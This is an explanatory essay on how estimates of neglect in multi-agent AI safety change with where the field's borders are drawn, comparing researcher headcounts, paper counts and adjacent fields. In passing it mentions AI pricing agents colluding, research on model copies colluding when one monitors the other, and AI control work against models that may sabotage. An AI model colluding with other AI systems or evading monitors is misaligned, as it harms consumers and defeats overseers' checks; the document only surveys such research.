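# How estimates of neglect in multi-agent AI safety depend on where the field's borders are drawn

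## Neglect estimates and the borders of multi-agent AI safety

Multi-agent AI safety is research on the risks that arise when AI systems interact with each other. Trading programs owned by rival firms can react to each other's orders until a market crashes, and pricing programs can settle on high prices although nobody told them to collude. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts such failures by the goals of the systems involved. In miscoordination, the systems share a goal but still get in each other's way. In conflict, their goals differ, and they reach an outcome that could be better for some of them without being worse for the rest. In collusion, they cooperate where people wanted them to compete, as the pricing programs do.

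It is hard to say how many people work on multi-agent AI safety. A 2025 list of technical AI safety organisations tags 11 full-time equivalents (FTEs, which count part-time work as fractions of full-time posts) as "multi-agent alignment". Economic design, a small field of economics that studies how to write rules for self-interested parties, had 367 registered authors in August 2026, according to IDEAS's *Top Institutions and Economists in the Field of Economic Design* (2026), a ranking drawn from the economics database RePEc. Authors are not FTEs, but these 367 would have to spend an average of only 3% of the working year on economic design for their total to be as low as 11 FTEs.

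Hammond and colleagues call multi-agent risks understudied, but they also describe decentralised coordination as a problem that researchers have studied well for decades. These claims are compatible because the first concerns deployed advanced AI agents (systems that pursue goals with some autonomy), while the decades of work mostly concern simpler systems that share a goal. Still, anyone who wants a single number for how neglected the field is has to decide whether to count that earlier work.

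### Why count effort at all

Funders and people choosing a career often compare problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness, a framework that the effective altruism movement made popular. Importance is how much good solving the whole problem would do. Tractability is how much of the problem a given proportional increase in effort would solve. Neglectedness is how little effort the problem already receives, and a neglect estimate is a figure for that effort.

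Existing effort matters because a newcomer usually adds less to a field that already has more people. The first people to enter can take the questions that look most valuable and most solvable, and later arrivals choose from what is left. One more full-time researcher enlarges a field of 11 by about 9%. If all 367 economic designers count as full colleagues, the field has 378 people and the same newcomer enlarges it by about 0.26%. If a hire's value is proportional to the percentage growth it brings, two funders who agree on the importance and tractability of multi-agent safety could still differ by a factor of 34 on that value because they drew the border in different places.

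As a rule of thumb, each additional researcher adds less than the one before, but this may not hold in very small fields. Someone working alone has no reviewers and no shared test environment, so the fifth researcher in a field may well add more than the second. A problem can also have few people working on it because many looked at it and found no way to make progress. In that case, the low count reflects poor tractability, not an opportunity.

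### Principals and delegation

A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an AI system acts. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) prefer the word "stakeholder" and classify situations by how many stakeholders delegate a task to how many AI systems, giving the number of stakeholders first.

| Delegation | Everyday example | Several AI systems? | Several principals? |
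|---|---|---|---|
| single/single | A student asks one assistant to plan a holiday | No | No |
| single/multi | A shopkeeper runs one system that orders stock and another that answers customers | Yes | No |
| multi/single | Three flatmates share one system that sets the heating | No | Yes |
| multi/multi | A buyer's agent haggles with a seller's agent over a used car | Yes | Yes |

Multi-agent AI safety covers interactions among AI systems, whether they serve one principal or several. Multi-principal AI safety is narrower and concerns systems that answer to several principals with differing aims. The heating system is an awkward case because it has no other AI system to interact with. It still belongs with multi-principal safety because the difficulty comes from the flatmates' disagreement, which remains even when they share one machine.

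The choice between these labels changes the count even within one document. Critch and Krueger describe 29 research directions, of which twelve concern single/single delegation, eight single/multi, five multi/single and four multi/multi. Twelve directions involve several AI systems and nine involve several principals, but only the four multi/multi directions involve both.

According to Schmidt Sciences' 2026 funding call, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, most of today's multi-agent deployments are teams that one actor orchestrates. For example, a software company might run one agent to write code, another to test it and another to release it. This is a multi-agent system because the agents interact and things can go wrong between them. When a release fails, it may be hard to tell which agent's action caused the failure, which researchers call the credit assignment problem. But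 the system has only one principal, the company, and therefore only one view of what a good release would be. The company can also read every log, rewrite every instruction, train the agents together and switch them all off.

A customer might also send its own agent to test the product. The customer wants to find faults before paying, the company wants to make the sale, and neither can rewrite the other's agent. Even if each agent serves its principal faithfully, the two could end up in conflict. Hammond and colleagues give this as a reason that aligning each AI system with its user is not enough.

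Deciding whether a company is one principal takes some judgement. Critch and Krueger treat an institution as a single stakeholder if it is internally aligned and organised well enough for an AI system to model it as one human, and they leave open when that condition holds. If the sales department instructs its agents to promise early delivery and the engineering department instructs its agents to refuse, the company has moved into multi/multi delegation, even though its software hasn't changed. Critch and Krueger expect this kind of shift to be common with powerful systems, because outsiders will want a share of control, the creators may disagree over how to use the system, and the creators will have commercial reasons to sell copies.

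Other cases involve several principals whose aims hardly clash. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model, on American driving conventions, under which drivers pull to the right for an emergency vehicle. They trained another copy on Indian conventions, under which drivers pull to the left. A vision model described road scenes to both. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. Two such cars might well have different owners, but both owners would want the emergency vehicle to get through. This multi-agent failure therefore counts as a multi-principal one only if the definition drops the requirement that the principals' aims differ.

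### Four adjacent fields

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) trains several learning systems in a shared environment. Each system tries actions and shifts towards those that earn more reward. Because all the systems learn at once, each one's surroundings keep changing. Hammond and colleagues observe that much of the work on cooperation in AI gives every system the same objective, like a team within a single company. MARL and multi-principal safety share the question of how a system will behave towards partners it never trained with, because agents with different principals will often interact without having trained together.

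Social choice is the theory of combining many people's preferences or judgements into one decision. Suppose the three flatmates rank three heating plans, the first as A, B, C, the second as B, C, A and the third as C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so every plan loses a pairwise majority vote to another plan and there is no winner. The shared question here is what a system should do when its principals disagree.

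Economists and game theorists study how parties behave when each one's best move depends on what the others do. Researchers in mechanism design, the main field of the 367 authors above, start with a desired outcome and look for rules that would lead self-interested parties to it. A standard example is the sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Bidders who know what the item is worth to them cannot gain by bidding any other amount, because their bid determines whether they win but not what they pay. Work on multi-principal safety has the same aim for AI agents, which is to find rules that would make good conduct the best option for every principal.

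AI governance studies the laws, standards and institutions through which societies direct the development and use of AI. It shares with multi-agent safety the question of who can make and enforce rules when no single party controls all the systems. How much of this field belongs in a neglect estimate depends on a disagreement that Critch and Krueger describe without claiming to settle. On the optimistic view, people will coordinate their use of powerful AI by non-technical means, as states did with the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which banned ozone-depleting chemicals fourteen years after scientists discovered the damage. If that is right, diplomats and regulators can do much of the work of coordination, and leaving them out of a count exaggerates the neglect. On the pessimistic view, people will struggle to coordinate without technical tools built in advance. Critch and Krueger cite, as part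 of their evidence for this view, the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which they trace to the trading algorithms of competing firms. If the pessimistic view is right, a large governance field would do little to fill a gap in technical research. Critch and Krueger advise preparing the technical solutions despite the disagreement.

### Where the borders go

A core count includes only work labeled as multi-agent or multi-principal AI safety. Wider counts add adjacent fields one at a time, first multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), then social choice, then economics and game theory, and finally AI governance.

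The order, which starts close to machine learning and ends with institutions, is for convenience. Nobody has shown that relevance declines from start to end, and for some problems it clearly does not. For example, social choice will help someone programming the flatmates' heating more than MARL will.

The size of each step also depends on how the added field is defined. "Economics" might mean the 367 authors in economic design, or it might mean game theory, for which IDEAS's *Top 10% Institutions and Economists in the Field of Game Theory* (2022) gives 1,211 authors as of March 2022. It might also mean all 74,012 economists and other authors whom IDEAS evaluated in August 2026, about two hundred times the number in economic design. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which counts jobs, gives 17,600 economists in the United States in 2024. A widened count described only as "including economics"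 could refer to any of these groups, so a narrower description such as "including economic design" is much more useful.

The fields also overlap, so adding up their totals overstates the number of people. Eight of the ten highest-ranked authors in economic design also appear in IDEAS's *Authors in Game Theory*. Hervé Moulin, who ranks first in economic design, is also a well-known social choice theorist, so simple addition could count him three times. The core overlaps with its neighbours too. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* lists among its authors Jakob Foerster, who works on MARL, Nisarg Shah, who works on social choice, and David Parkes, who works on mechanism design. All three might belong to the core if counted by publication, but not if counted by job title. A sound count with wider borders therefore needs a list of individuals, or at least a deduction for people who belong to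 more than one field.

### Effort, output and progress

Effort is the people, hours and money that go into a field. Output is what the field produces that can be counted, such as papers or datasets. Progress is how much the problem has shrunk. The neglectedness scale is meant to measure effort, but people often use whichever figure is available, and the three can differ greatly.

A register like IDEAS overstates present effort in a field because it counts people but classifies them by their past papers. An author qualifies as a game theorist if five or more of their working papers have appeared in the game theory bulletin of NEP, an announcement service for new economics research. For authors who published their first paper less than ten years ago, a quarter of their papers is enough. Someone who wrote five papers on bargaining decades ago and has worked on taxation ever since still qualifies.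 The list of game theorists by name also includes the late Nobel laureates John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, though the economic design ranking leaves out authors known to have died.

Progress is harder to measure. The driving experiment offers a crude measure, because a method that cut the failures from 31 in 40 to 2 in 40 would be progress on that one problem, however much work it took. Few multi-agent problems have even a crude measure. Schmidt Sciences names the shortage of realistic, reproducible test environments as a bottleneck and notes that progress is hard to compare without them. This is probably part of why people count researchers instead.

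Counts of current effort can also mislead because they leave out old results. William Vickrey published his analysis of the second-price auction in 1961, and a designer of markets for AI agents can use it without hiring researchers. If few people work on that result today, a count will make the topic look neglected even though the basic question was answered over sixty years ago. A count can also make a topic look less neglected than it is. Hundreds of economists may be studying auctions this year without any of them examining whether Vickrey's result still holds when a bidder can copy itself and bid under several names.

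## Counts of researchers

The figure of 11 FTEs for multi-agent alignment comes from Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a headcount of the AI safety field organisation by organisation. McAleese searched the web for AI safety organisations, partly with an AI research tool, and used data from Ryan Kidd of MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. He gave each organisation a founding year, one category and a number of FTEs. He estimated the FTEs from the organisation's team page, LinkedIn, and its publications and their authors, and called each estimate "an intuitive guess based on this information".

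He estimates that in 2025 there were about 600 FTEs in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work, which includes policy, governance and advocacy. His estimates in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) were about 300 and 100. He rounded these up from table totals of 277 and 86, with 95% ranges of 99–558 and 41–203. He gives no ranges for 2025, although he relied on much the same kind of guesswork.

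The 2025 totals differ slightly between text and tables. In the text, McAleese gives 629 technical FTEs, of which 604 are at organisations still active in 2025, but the total in his table is 645. The table's rows add up to 629, and subtracting the three groups that had closed (25 FTEs) leaves 604, so 645 is wrong. It probably comes from an earlier version that listed Apart Research, a non-profit research lab, twice. A reader spotted the duplicate and McAleese promised to remove it. For non-technical staff, the text gives 500 FTEs at 49 organisations, while the table has 489 at 45. These discrepancies are tiny for AI safety as a whole, but the difference of 16 FTEs between 629 and 645 is larger than the whole multi-agent category.

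The two lists also treat unaffiliated people differently. In 2022, McAleese added 80 technical researchers who posted on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for the field, but worked at none of the listed organisations. The 2025 table has no such line and lists only two individuals, Stephen Byrnes and Roman Yampolskiy. A doctoral student working on multi-agent safety in an ordinary computer science department could therefore have been counted in 2022 but would be missing from the 2025 table.

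### Which organisations belong in the core

The 11 FTEs come from two entries, with 8 in the group of Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and 3 at Softmax, a company Emmett Shear co-founded. Because every organisation gets exactly one category, a group that spends a third of its time on multi-agent problems adds nothing to the total, while a group that spends two thirds on them adds all its FTEs.

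At least two other organisations could reasonably be given the label. The Alignment of Complex Systems group (ACS), based in Prague, studies systems of many interacting AIs and humans. McAleese gives it 5 FTEs and the category "interdisciplinary". The Center on Long-Term Risk also has 5 FTEs, and its technical research is mostly on multi-agent systems and decision theory, but McAleese lists it in the non-technical table. Filtering the technical table by category therefore misses both. Including them brings the core count to 21.

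A looser reading would add groups that study how an AI system should serve many people. The Meaning Alignment Institute has 3 FTEs under "value learning", and the AI Objectives Institute has 16 in the non-technical table. Both appear under the multi-agent heading of Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), which sorts the field by research agenda. Including them brings the core to 40, though 16 of those depend on one guess about the AI Objectives Institute.

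Whether these last 19 FTEs belong in the count depends on the distinction between agents and principals. Much of their work concerns people who disagree about what AI should do, like the flatmates who share a heating system, and this problem can arise with only one AI system. A strict definition of multi-agent safety excludes these researchers and brings the count back to 21, but they are among the most relevant people on the list for someone interested in multi-principal safety.

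Two omissions are harder to correct. McAleese gives Google DeepMind 30 technical FTEs under a miscellaneous heading, so his table doesn't show how many of them work on multi-agent risks. He says he counted teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), so the 30 may not include DeepMind researchers such as Joel Leibo and Nenad Tomašev, whose papers Arb Research lists among the year's multi-agent work. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation among AI systems, is in neither table. McAleese does count 15 people at Open Philanthropy, a much larger funder, though a funder's staff are arguably not researchers. Just five qualifying people at the foundation would raise a core of 21 by about a quarter.

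The core appears to have grown from 12 researchers in 2022 to 21 in 2025, but some of that growth may come from more accurate counts of the same people. McAleese's 2022 tables give 3 researchers to Conitzer's lab, 2 to ACS, 2 to Encultured AI (a company that Andrew Critch co-founded) and 5 to the Center on Long-Term Risk. The 2022 ranges for these four groups add up to between 10 and 31. Adding the ends of the ranges exaggerates the uncertainty, since all four guesses are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction, but the 2025 total is well inside that span. Conitzer's lab alone went from 3 to 8, and 8 was already the top of its range in 2022.

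### How many people the list misses

McAleese's 2022 model put the number of technical safety researchers in 2016 below 50. The 2025 version puts it above 100. A reader who commented on the 2025 count noticed that such revisions always went upwards. This would be expected if McAleese kept discovering people who had already been in the field for years. Extrapolating from past revisions, the reader suggested that the true number of technical researchers is probably 50 to 100% higher than the present count, or between 900 and 1,200.

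McAleese gave two possible reasons for the pattern. He had included more organisations than before, which is roughly the mechanism the reader had in mind, and he had changed how he reconstructed earlier years. His old model had each organisation grow steadily from one FTE to its current size, while the new one uses the current size for every year since the founding. DeepMind began in 2010 and has 30 safety FTEs in the table, so the new model gives it 30 in 2010, which is certainly wrong. Revisions caused by this change in method are not evidence that people are missing from today's count, so the 50 to 100% estimate is too high to the extent that it relies on them.

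Comparing the two non-technical lists avoids this problem, because it does not involve the model. Of the 489 FTEs in the 2025 table, 128 are at organisations that existed by 2022 but were absent from that year's non-technical table. The Ada Lovelace Institute in Britain and the AI Now Institute in the United States, both policy research organisations founded before 2019, account for 15 each. If the organisations behind those 128 FTEs were half their present size in 2022, the 2022 table missed 64 people, roughly 75% of the 86 it counted. This is within the range that the reader proposed, although McAleese may also have loosened the criteria for including organisations. The 2022 technical table also left out some organisations, such as the Stanford Center for AI Safety, which dates from 2018 and has 20 FTEs in the 2025 table.

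An older estimate gives some idea of how much depends on the way universities enter the count. Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, described how 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, had arrived at about 400 people, with a 90% interval of 200 to 1,000. He left out people still training for the work, and those whose work might reduce the risk only indirectly. He then used three methods and took their geometric mean:

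| Method | Technical FTEs (mean and 90% range) | Governance and strategy FTEs (mean and 90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Staff listed in AI Watch, a database of people and organisations | 196 (76–536) | 151 (51–359) |
| Gavin Leech's estimate, which includes a share of academic research | 580 (125–1,848) | 100 (48–268) |
| McAleese's 2022 tables, slightly re-sorted | 267 (110–552) | 81 (36–193) |

Hilton estimated the number of people doing technical work in two ways. The method that credits a share of academic research gives three times as many people as the staff database. The ranges overlap, so the difference might be partly chance. But multi-agent safety draws heavily on university researchers in game theory and computer science who may never have joined anything with "AI safety" in its name. A list of organisations is therefore probably a worse guide to multi-agent safety than to interpretability,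 which several companies exist solely to work on.

Estimates of staff at large companies differ in a similar way. Arb Research counts over 500 FTEs who "in some sense" adjust models' behaviour during and after training, most of them at the major AI developers. McAleese counts 90 technical FTEs across Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The figures differ mostly because of how they define safety work, since much of the work Arb Research counts is also ordinary product development. *Safety Research & Resources*, a web overview of the field, attributes to 80,000 Hours a newer figure of "several thousand people" working on major AI risks, including staff at large developers and universities. That figure is second-hand and covers all major AI risks, so comparing it with the 400 does not show that the field grew tenfold.

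If the core were undercounted by the same 50 to 100% as the whole field, 11 would become 17 to 22, and 21 would become 32 to 42. The true correction might be larger, because many of the relevant people work in universities. The count for a particular group could also be too high. Conitzer, for instance, has long published on voting and auctions, and if half of his group's time went to such topics, the tagged core would shrink from 11 to 7. Another way to look for missing people is to check papers by authors outside the known safety organisations.

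### Counting by agenda

Arb Research, a consultancy, starts from research agendas, whereas McAleese starts from employers. For each agenda, its staff list some of the people involved, the funders, the year's papers and an estimated number of FTEs. They worked only from public information and spent about two hours on each entry. The 2025 edition is the first with a section for approaches that put multiple agents first, and that section contains six agendas.

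| Agenda | What it covers | Estimated FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| Aligning to context | Fitting AI to good human practices and institutions | 5 |
| Aligning to the social contract | Deriving rules for AI from ideals of civic deliberation | 5–10 |
| Theory for aligning multiple AIs | Game-theoretic models of how AI agents interact | 10 |
| Tools for aligning multiple AIs | Designing, testing and auditing multi-agent systems | 10–15 |
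| Aligned to who? | Technical ways to respect a plurality of values and cultures | 5–15 |
| Aligning what? | Treating institutions, markets and cultures as things to align | 5–10 |

The six ranges add up to 40–65 FTEs, but Arb Research warns that the same person can appear under several agendas. Seven of the nine names under tools for aligning multiple AIs also appear under theory, including Conitzer, Critch and Lewis Hammond, the first author of *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. All ten names under "Aligning what?" also appear under theory. Conitzer is listed a third time, under "Aligned to who?".

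How much to deduct depends on what the ranges measure. If Arb Research split each person's time among the agendas, the total of 40–65 already avoids double counting. If it counted Conitzer as a full researcher each time, the theory and tools agendas together might contain little more than the 10 to 15 FTEs of the larger one. Arb Research does not specify which it did when it describes the review's methods. The review also lists only "some names", so the repeated ones may be the best known.

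The theory and tools agendas are the closest to a strict definition of multi-agent safety, and their total of 20–25 is near the 21 from McAleese's re-sorted table. The match is partly luck, because Arb Research includes university researchers, such as Gillian Hadfield and Zhijing Jin, who have no entry of their own in McAleese's tables. The 21 also includes every FTE that McAleese assigns to four organisations, even if some of their work is on other topics. Still, two rough methods with different gaps both give a core in the tens, and both would have to be badly wrong for the true figure to be in the hundreds without counting the adjacent fields.

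Two of the other four agendas in Arb Research's multi-agent section, "Aligned to who?" and "Aligning to the social contract", cover much of social choice theorists' work on AI, including cases with one AI system and many people. Arb Research deliberately leaves out policy and strategy. Its multi-agent section therefore includes much of social choice but excludes governance, while McAleese's full dataset includes a lot of governance work and almost no academic social choice.

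### Adding the adjacent fields

None of these sources has a count of MARL researchers, and MARL has no register like the one economists keep. Conference papers allow a rough guess. The International Conference on Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems (AAMAS), a main venue for the field, publishes something like 200 full papers a year. At three or four authors each, and allowing for people with more than one paper, that would be about 600 people. Many of them work on robots, auctions or voting and do no reinforcement learning, but plenty of MARL research appears at the big general machine learning conferences instead. An estimate of 1,000 people seems reasonable as an order of magnitude, but 300 or 3,000 would not be absurd. Conference attendance would be no better as a measure, since it varies with location and includes people who came for other topics.

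Social choice is a smaller field and also lacks a good register. The Society for Social Choice and Welfare holds an international meeting every two years, and a fair guess is that a few hundred people take part. Economists and philosophers are well represented there, but computer scientists who study voting rules often go to AAMAS or to conferences on economics and computation, so counting only the society's participants misses some of them. Adding participants from the other conferences counts some people twice. Society membership is a weak substitute, because people join for a journal or a cheaper conference ticket and let their membership lapse when they no longer need either. The figure of 300 used below could easily be off by a factor of two.

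Economists can be counted from the IDEAS lists, which have 1,211 authors in game theory and 367 in economic design. The total is 1,578 if no one is on both lists. Among the ten highest-ranked economic designers, four in five are also on the game theory list, and if that held for all 367, the total would be about 1,280. The overlap is probably smaller further down, because the most prominent authors tend to have written on more subjects. A reasonable range is therefore 1,300 to 1,600, before subtracting those who are also social choice theorists. Counting all 74,012 economists and other authors on IDEAS would give a number far larger than every other figure, and would include thousands of people who work on inflation or labour markets.

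One of McAleese's two measures for AI governance uses Google Scholar, where researchers choose their own subject tags. He found over 300 people with the tag "AI governance" in 2025, up from 45 in 2022. Tags are easy to add and people follow fashion, so some of the increase may come from academics who relabelled their existing interests. Civil servants who write the rules often have no profile, so they aren't counted.

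The other measure is McAleese's non-technical table. It lists 489 FTEs, including 50 at the European AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI law, and 20 at Pause AI, a protest movement. The total is 468 without the Center on Long-Term Risk and the AI Objectives Institute, which the wide core already includes. It falls to 363 if everything McAleese labels as advocacy, forecasting, whistleblower support or watchdog work is also removed. The right figure depends on what the count is for. Regulators may do a great deal to prevent conflict between AI systems, but a count of people researching the problem should leave most of them out. Broad institutes are another source of error. A commenter on the 2022 estimate said that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington, had well under ten researchers focused on safety. McAleese kept his figure of 10, and in 2025 he gave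 the centre 20.

Since many people fit two or more of these fields, the simplest rule is to count each person once, inside the narrowest border that includes them. Conitzer would then count toward the core and not again toward social choice or economics. The rule has little effect on the wide totals, since removing all 40 members of the largest core from a field of 1,300 game theorists reduces that field by only 3%. It affects the core much more, because moving one group of eight changes the count by a third or more. Dividing each person's time among the fields would be more accurate, but nobody has published the data for it.

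The apparent effect of including a field also depends on the order in which fields are added. Governance comes last here, and its 400 people add only about 15% to a total already in the thousands. Adding them directly to a core of 21 would multiply it by twenty. Anyone quoting the effect of including a field should therefore state what was already in the count.

The table below uses 400 for governance, a figure between the two measures, and 1,400 for economics and game theory. It counts FTEs in the core but people in the other fields. In the last column, everyone inside a border counts as a full contributor, before any weighting for relevance. All totals from MARL onwards are rough orders of magnitude. If there were 300 MARL researchers instead of 1,000, the total with all four fields would be about 2,400, and with 3,000 it would be about 5,100.

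| Border | Added at this step | Running total | Increase from one more researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core, McAleese's "multi-agent alignment" category only | 11 FTEs | 11 | 9% |
| Core with ACS and the Center on Long-Term Risk | 10 FTEs | 21 | 5% |
| Core with groups that study many people's values | 19 FTEs | 40 | 2.5% |
| Plus MARL | About 1,000 people (guess from conference papers) | About 1,000 | 0.1% |
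| Plus social choice | About 300 people (guess from society meetings) | About 1,300 | 0.08% |
| Plus game theory and economic design | About 1,400 authors (IDEAS, less an allowance for overlap) | About 2,700 | 0.04% |
| Plus AI governance | About 400 people (Google Scholar tags and McAleese's table) | About 3,100 | 0.03% |
| Same, with all economists on IDEAS | 74,012 authors in place of the 1,400 | About 76,000 | 0.001% |

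## Counts of papers

A count of papers can include researchers whom a list of organisations misses, because a paper counts wherever its authors work. But it measures output rather than effort, so a year's work that ends in a rejected manuscript adds nothing, and one project split into three papers counts three times.

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) presents the AI Safety Research Tracker, a database of 55,794 papers. It covers every paper accepted from 2019 to 2026 by ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main general conferences on machine learning, except for NeurIPS 2026, which had not yet taken place. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to classify it as AI safety, ethics and fairness, reliability (including truthfulness and explainability), or general capabilities. It put 2,328 papers (4.2%) in AI safety and sorted them into 17 subdomains. Interpretability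 is the largest, with 657 papers. Multi-agent safety has 45, which is 1.9% of the safety papers and 0.08% of all papers.

The number of AI safety papers per year rose from 9 in 2019 to 370 in 2024 and 999 in 2026, so a total over eight years is a poor guide to present effort. If the number of multi-agent papers grew at the same rate as the rest, about 19 of the 45 date from 2026. Assuming four authors per paper and three months of work per author, those 19 papers took about 19 person-years, close to the 21 FTEs in the re-sorted list of organisations. Either assumption could easily be wrong by a factor of two, so this is only a weak check.

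The figure of 45 also depends on how the tracker's team classified papers. Each safety paper has exactly one subdomain (the 17 subdomain totals add up to 2,328). A paper that tests whether two copies of a model will collude when one has to monitor the other could reasonably go under monitoring, scalable oversight (how people can supervise systems that outperform them), scheming and deception, or multi-agent safety. It would add to the 45 only if it were classified under multi-agent safety.

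Counts also depend on which publications are included. The tracker leaves out workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, though its team acknowledges that much AI safety work appears in those forms. Across eight years of conference proceedings, it contains only 9 papers on AI control, which looks for ways to get useful work from a model that may be trying to sabotage it. Arb Research's review of 2025 includes preprints and blog posts, and its page *Black-box safety (understand and control current model behaviour)* lists 22. The tracker also doesn't cover AAMAS, the specialist conference that many multi-agent researchers prefer.

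The classes also keep some papers out of the count. A paper about several learning agents goes into general capabilities unless its title and abstract present it as safety research. For example, ICLR's *Downloads 2025* (2025) lists "ACC-Collab: An Actor-Critic Approach to Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration". Judging by its title, it is about making language models work together better, so general capabilities is probably the right class. But a paper with the same method and a paragraph on preventing coordination failures might go into AI safety. A classifier could also put work on combining many people's values under either ethics and fairness or alignment training. The 45 therefore better reflects how many authors describe their work as multi-agent safety than how many papers would help with the problem, and it may leave out most of the work on systems with several principals.

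### Papers from outside the safety organisations

The team behind the tracker also searched the full texts of the safety papers for links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and counted an author's affiliation or a line in the acknowledgements as a link. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose text the team could retrieve, 150 had a link, compared with 5 of 9 in 2019. The organisations on the list published more papers each year, but authors with no visible link to them account for most of the field's growth.

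The team estimates that its search missed about 10% of affiliations. Correcting for this would raise the 150 to about 167, which is still under a fifth of the papers. The criterion is also broad. Mila, a large AI institute in Montreal, is on the list although many of its members do not work on safety. 120 papers from all years credit Open Philanthropy, which funds many university researchers.

McAleese's headcount starts from organisations, so his list could include every dedicated safety organisation and still leave out most of the people who publish safety papers at these conferences. Five in six of the papers come from elsewhere, but multiplying his figures by six would be wrong because the number of papers is not a reliable measure of effort. A doctoral student might write one safety paper and spend the rest of the year on image recognition, while a full-time safety researcher might publish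 only blog posts, which the tracker doesn't count. The share of effort outside the organisations is therefore probably smaller than the share of papers.

Over all years, about 600 of roughly 2,300 safety papers had a link to a listed organisation or funder. At that rate, about 12 of the 45 multi-agent papers would have one, though the true number could be lower because the field relies on university researchers.

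### How a survey of three companies found none

An older survey gives an even lower figure. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They assigned each paper to the best fit among 11 categories. They found 31 papers on better ways of using human feedback in training and 19 on mechanistic interpretability, but none on multi-agent safety.

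The survey's count of zero multi-agent papers among the companies' 80 safety papers could be due to chance. If 1.9% of the companies' safety papers were about multi-agent safety, as in the tracker, a sample of 80 would contain 1.5 such papers on average and none about one time in five. The survey therefore can't show that the companies did less multi-agent work than everyone else.

The count of zero also depends on which papers could enter the sample. Delaney and colleagues took papers from the companies' websites and searched arXiv, the main preprint server for computer science, for papers with a first author at one of the companies and a safety-related term in the title. They explain in a footnote that this left out relevant multi-agent papers from DeepMind, because the first author worked elsewhere, the company's website didn't link to the paper, or the title lacked the right words. They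 cite four such papers from the period their report covers, on subjects that include norms and cooperation. Adding these would bring the count to 4 of 84, or about 5%, and place multi-agent safety above honest AI and power-seeking, which have 3 papers each.

Requiring a first author at the company may explain many of the omissions. In the tracker, Google DeepMind appears on 107 safety papers and is the lead organisation for 42 of them. These figures cover different years and conferences, but they suggest a count limited to papers a company led can miss more than half of those its staff helped write.

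There is still a case for leaving the four papers out. Delaney and colleagues were looking for research on large-scale accidents and misuse, and a paper about cooperation in a simulated world might have no bearing on either. But they also say that their count of zero understates how much work companies do on multi-agent risks. DeepMind had a team for game theory and multi-agent research, although that team didn't describe its work as safety. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind sat on the board of the Cooperative AI Foundation.

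### What companies gain from multi-agent safety

Companies don't publish everything, so Delaney and colleagues also considered whether reputation, regulation or the usefulness of its products would give a company reason to do each kind of research.

When two companies' agents cause harm through a long exchange of messages, it may be unclear who is to blame, whereas a chatbot that explains how to build a weapon is easily traced to the company that made it. Each company's reputation is then at less risk, and lawmakers have trouble writing a rule that gives anyone a clear duty. Testing a solution may also require rival developers to work together, which could raise antitrust concerns, although the law often lets companies cooperate on matters such as technical standards.

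A stronger reason for companies to work on multi-agent safety is that customers will want agents that can deal with other agents. Even so, Delaney and colleagues did not expect the incentives for this work to grow much. They concluded that it might progress slowly without support from governments, philanthropists, civil society or academics.

That forecast dates from 2024, and products built from several agents have since become common. The usefulness argument is strongest for these products, because a company that sells a team of coding agents loses customers if the agents overwrite each other's work. Most of today's multi-agent deployments are teams run by one actor, so companies have a commercial reason to solve many of the problems that arise in them.

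Customer complaints give companies much less reason to prevent harm when the agents serve different principals and the harm falls on someone else. If two shops' pricing agents collude, both shops earn more, and neither has any reason to complain to the company that supplied the agents. Companies could therefore publish more papers on multi-agent safety without making multi-principal safety any less neglected. To show whether they are reducing that neglect too, a count would have to separate out the multi-principal papers.

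### Counts with other definitions

AI safety research has no accepted definition. *How we define AI safety tools*, from ETO, a Georgetown University project that tracks research trends, explains that ETO's staff had to write their own. Other surveys also use their own definitions, which differ a great deal.

The closest match to the tracker comes from a study of whether AI safety research addresses harm to Black people. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) covers 69,290 papers at ten conferences from 2020 to 2025. A language model screened the papers for safety or ethics, then checked each candidate again with longer instructions and dropped those in which safety or ethics was only a minor topic. This left 2,182 safety papers.

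For 2025, Silva finds 1,282 safety papers, or 6.4% of accepted papers, while the tracker has 744, or 6.1%. The totals differ mainly because Silva covers seven more conferences, including the main ones on language processing. The shares are close, but the surveys are not fully independent, since both used DeepSeek models and nearly the same class names.

Their counts of multi-agent papers are much further apart, with 19 in Silva and 45 in the tracker. Some of the difference comes from 2026, which Silva leaves out. Without the 19 or so papers that the tracker may have from that year, its count would be about 26. That is still about seven more than Silva's, even though Silva covers over three times as many conferences. Silva's second reading probably explains part of this gap, because it removed almost a third of the safety candidates, but a few borderline decisions could also produce a gap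 this small.

Silva's checks don't show how reliable the multi-agent label is. A second language model agreed with the first on a paper's broad group of subdomains 85% of the time. But multi-agent safety and scalable oversight are in the same group, so the models counted as agreeing even if they disagreed about which of the two a paper belonged to. A person who reviewed disagreements from the first screening found game theory papers that should have been dropped, including some that mentioned fairness only as a motivating example. Papers on the border with game theory are evidently hard to classify from an abstract.

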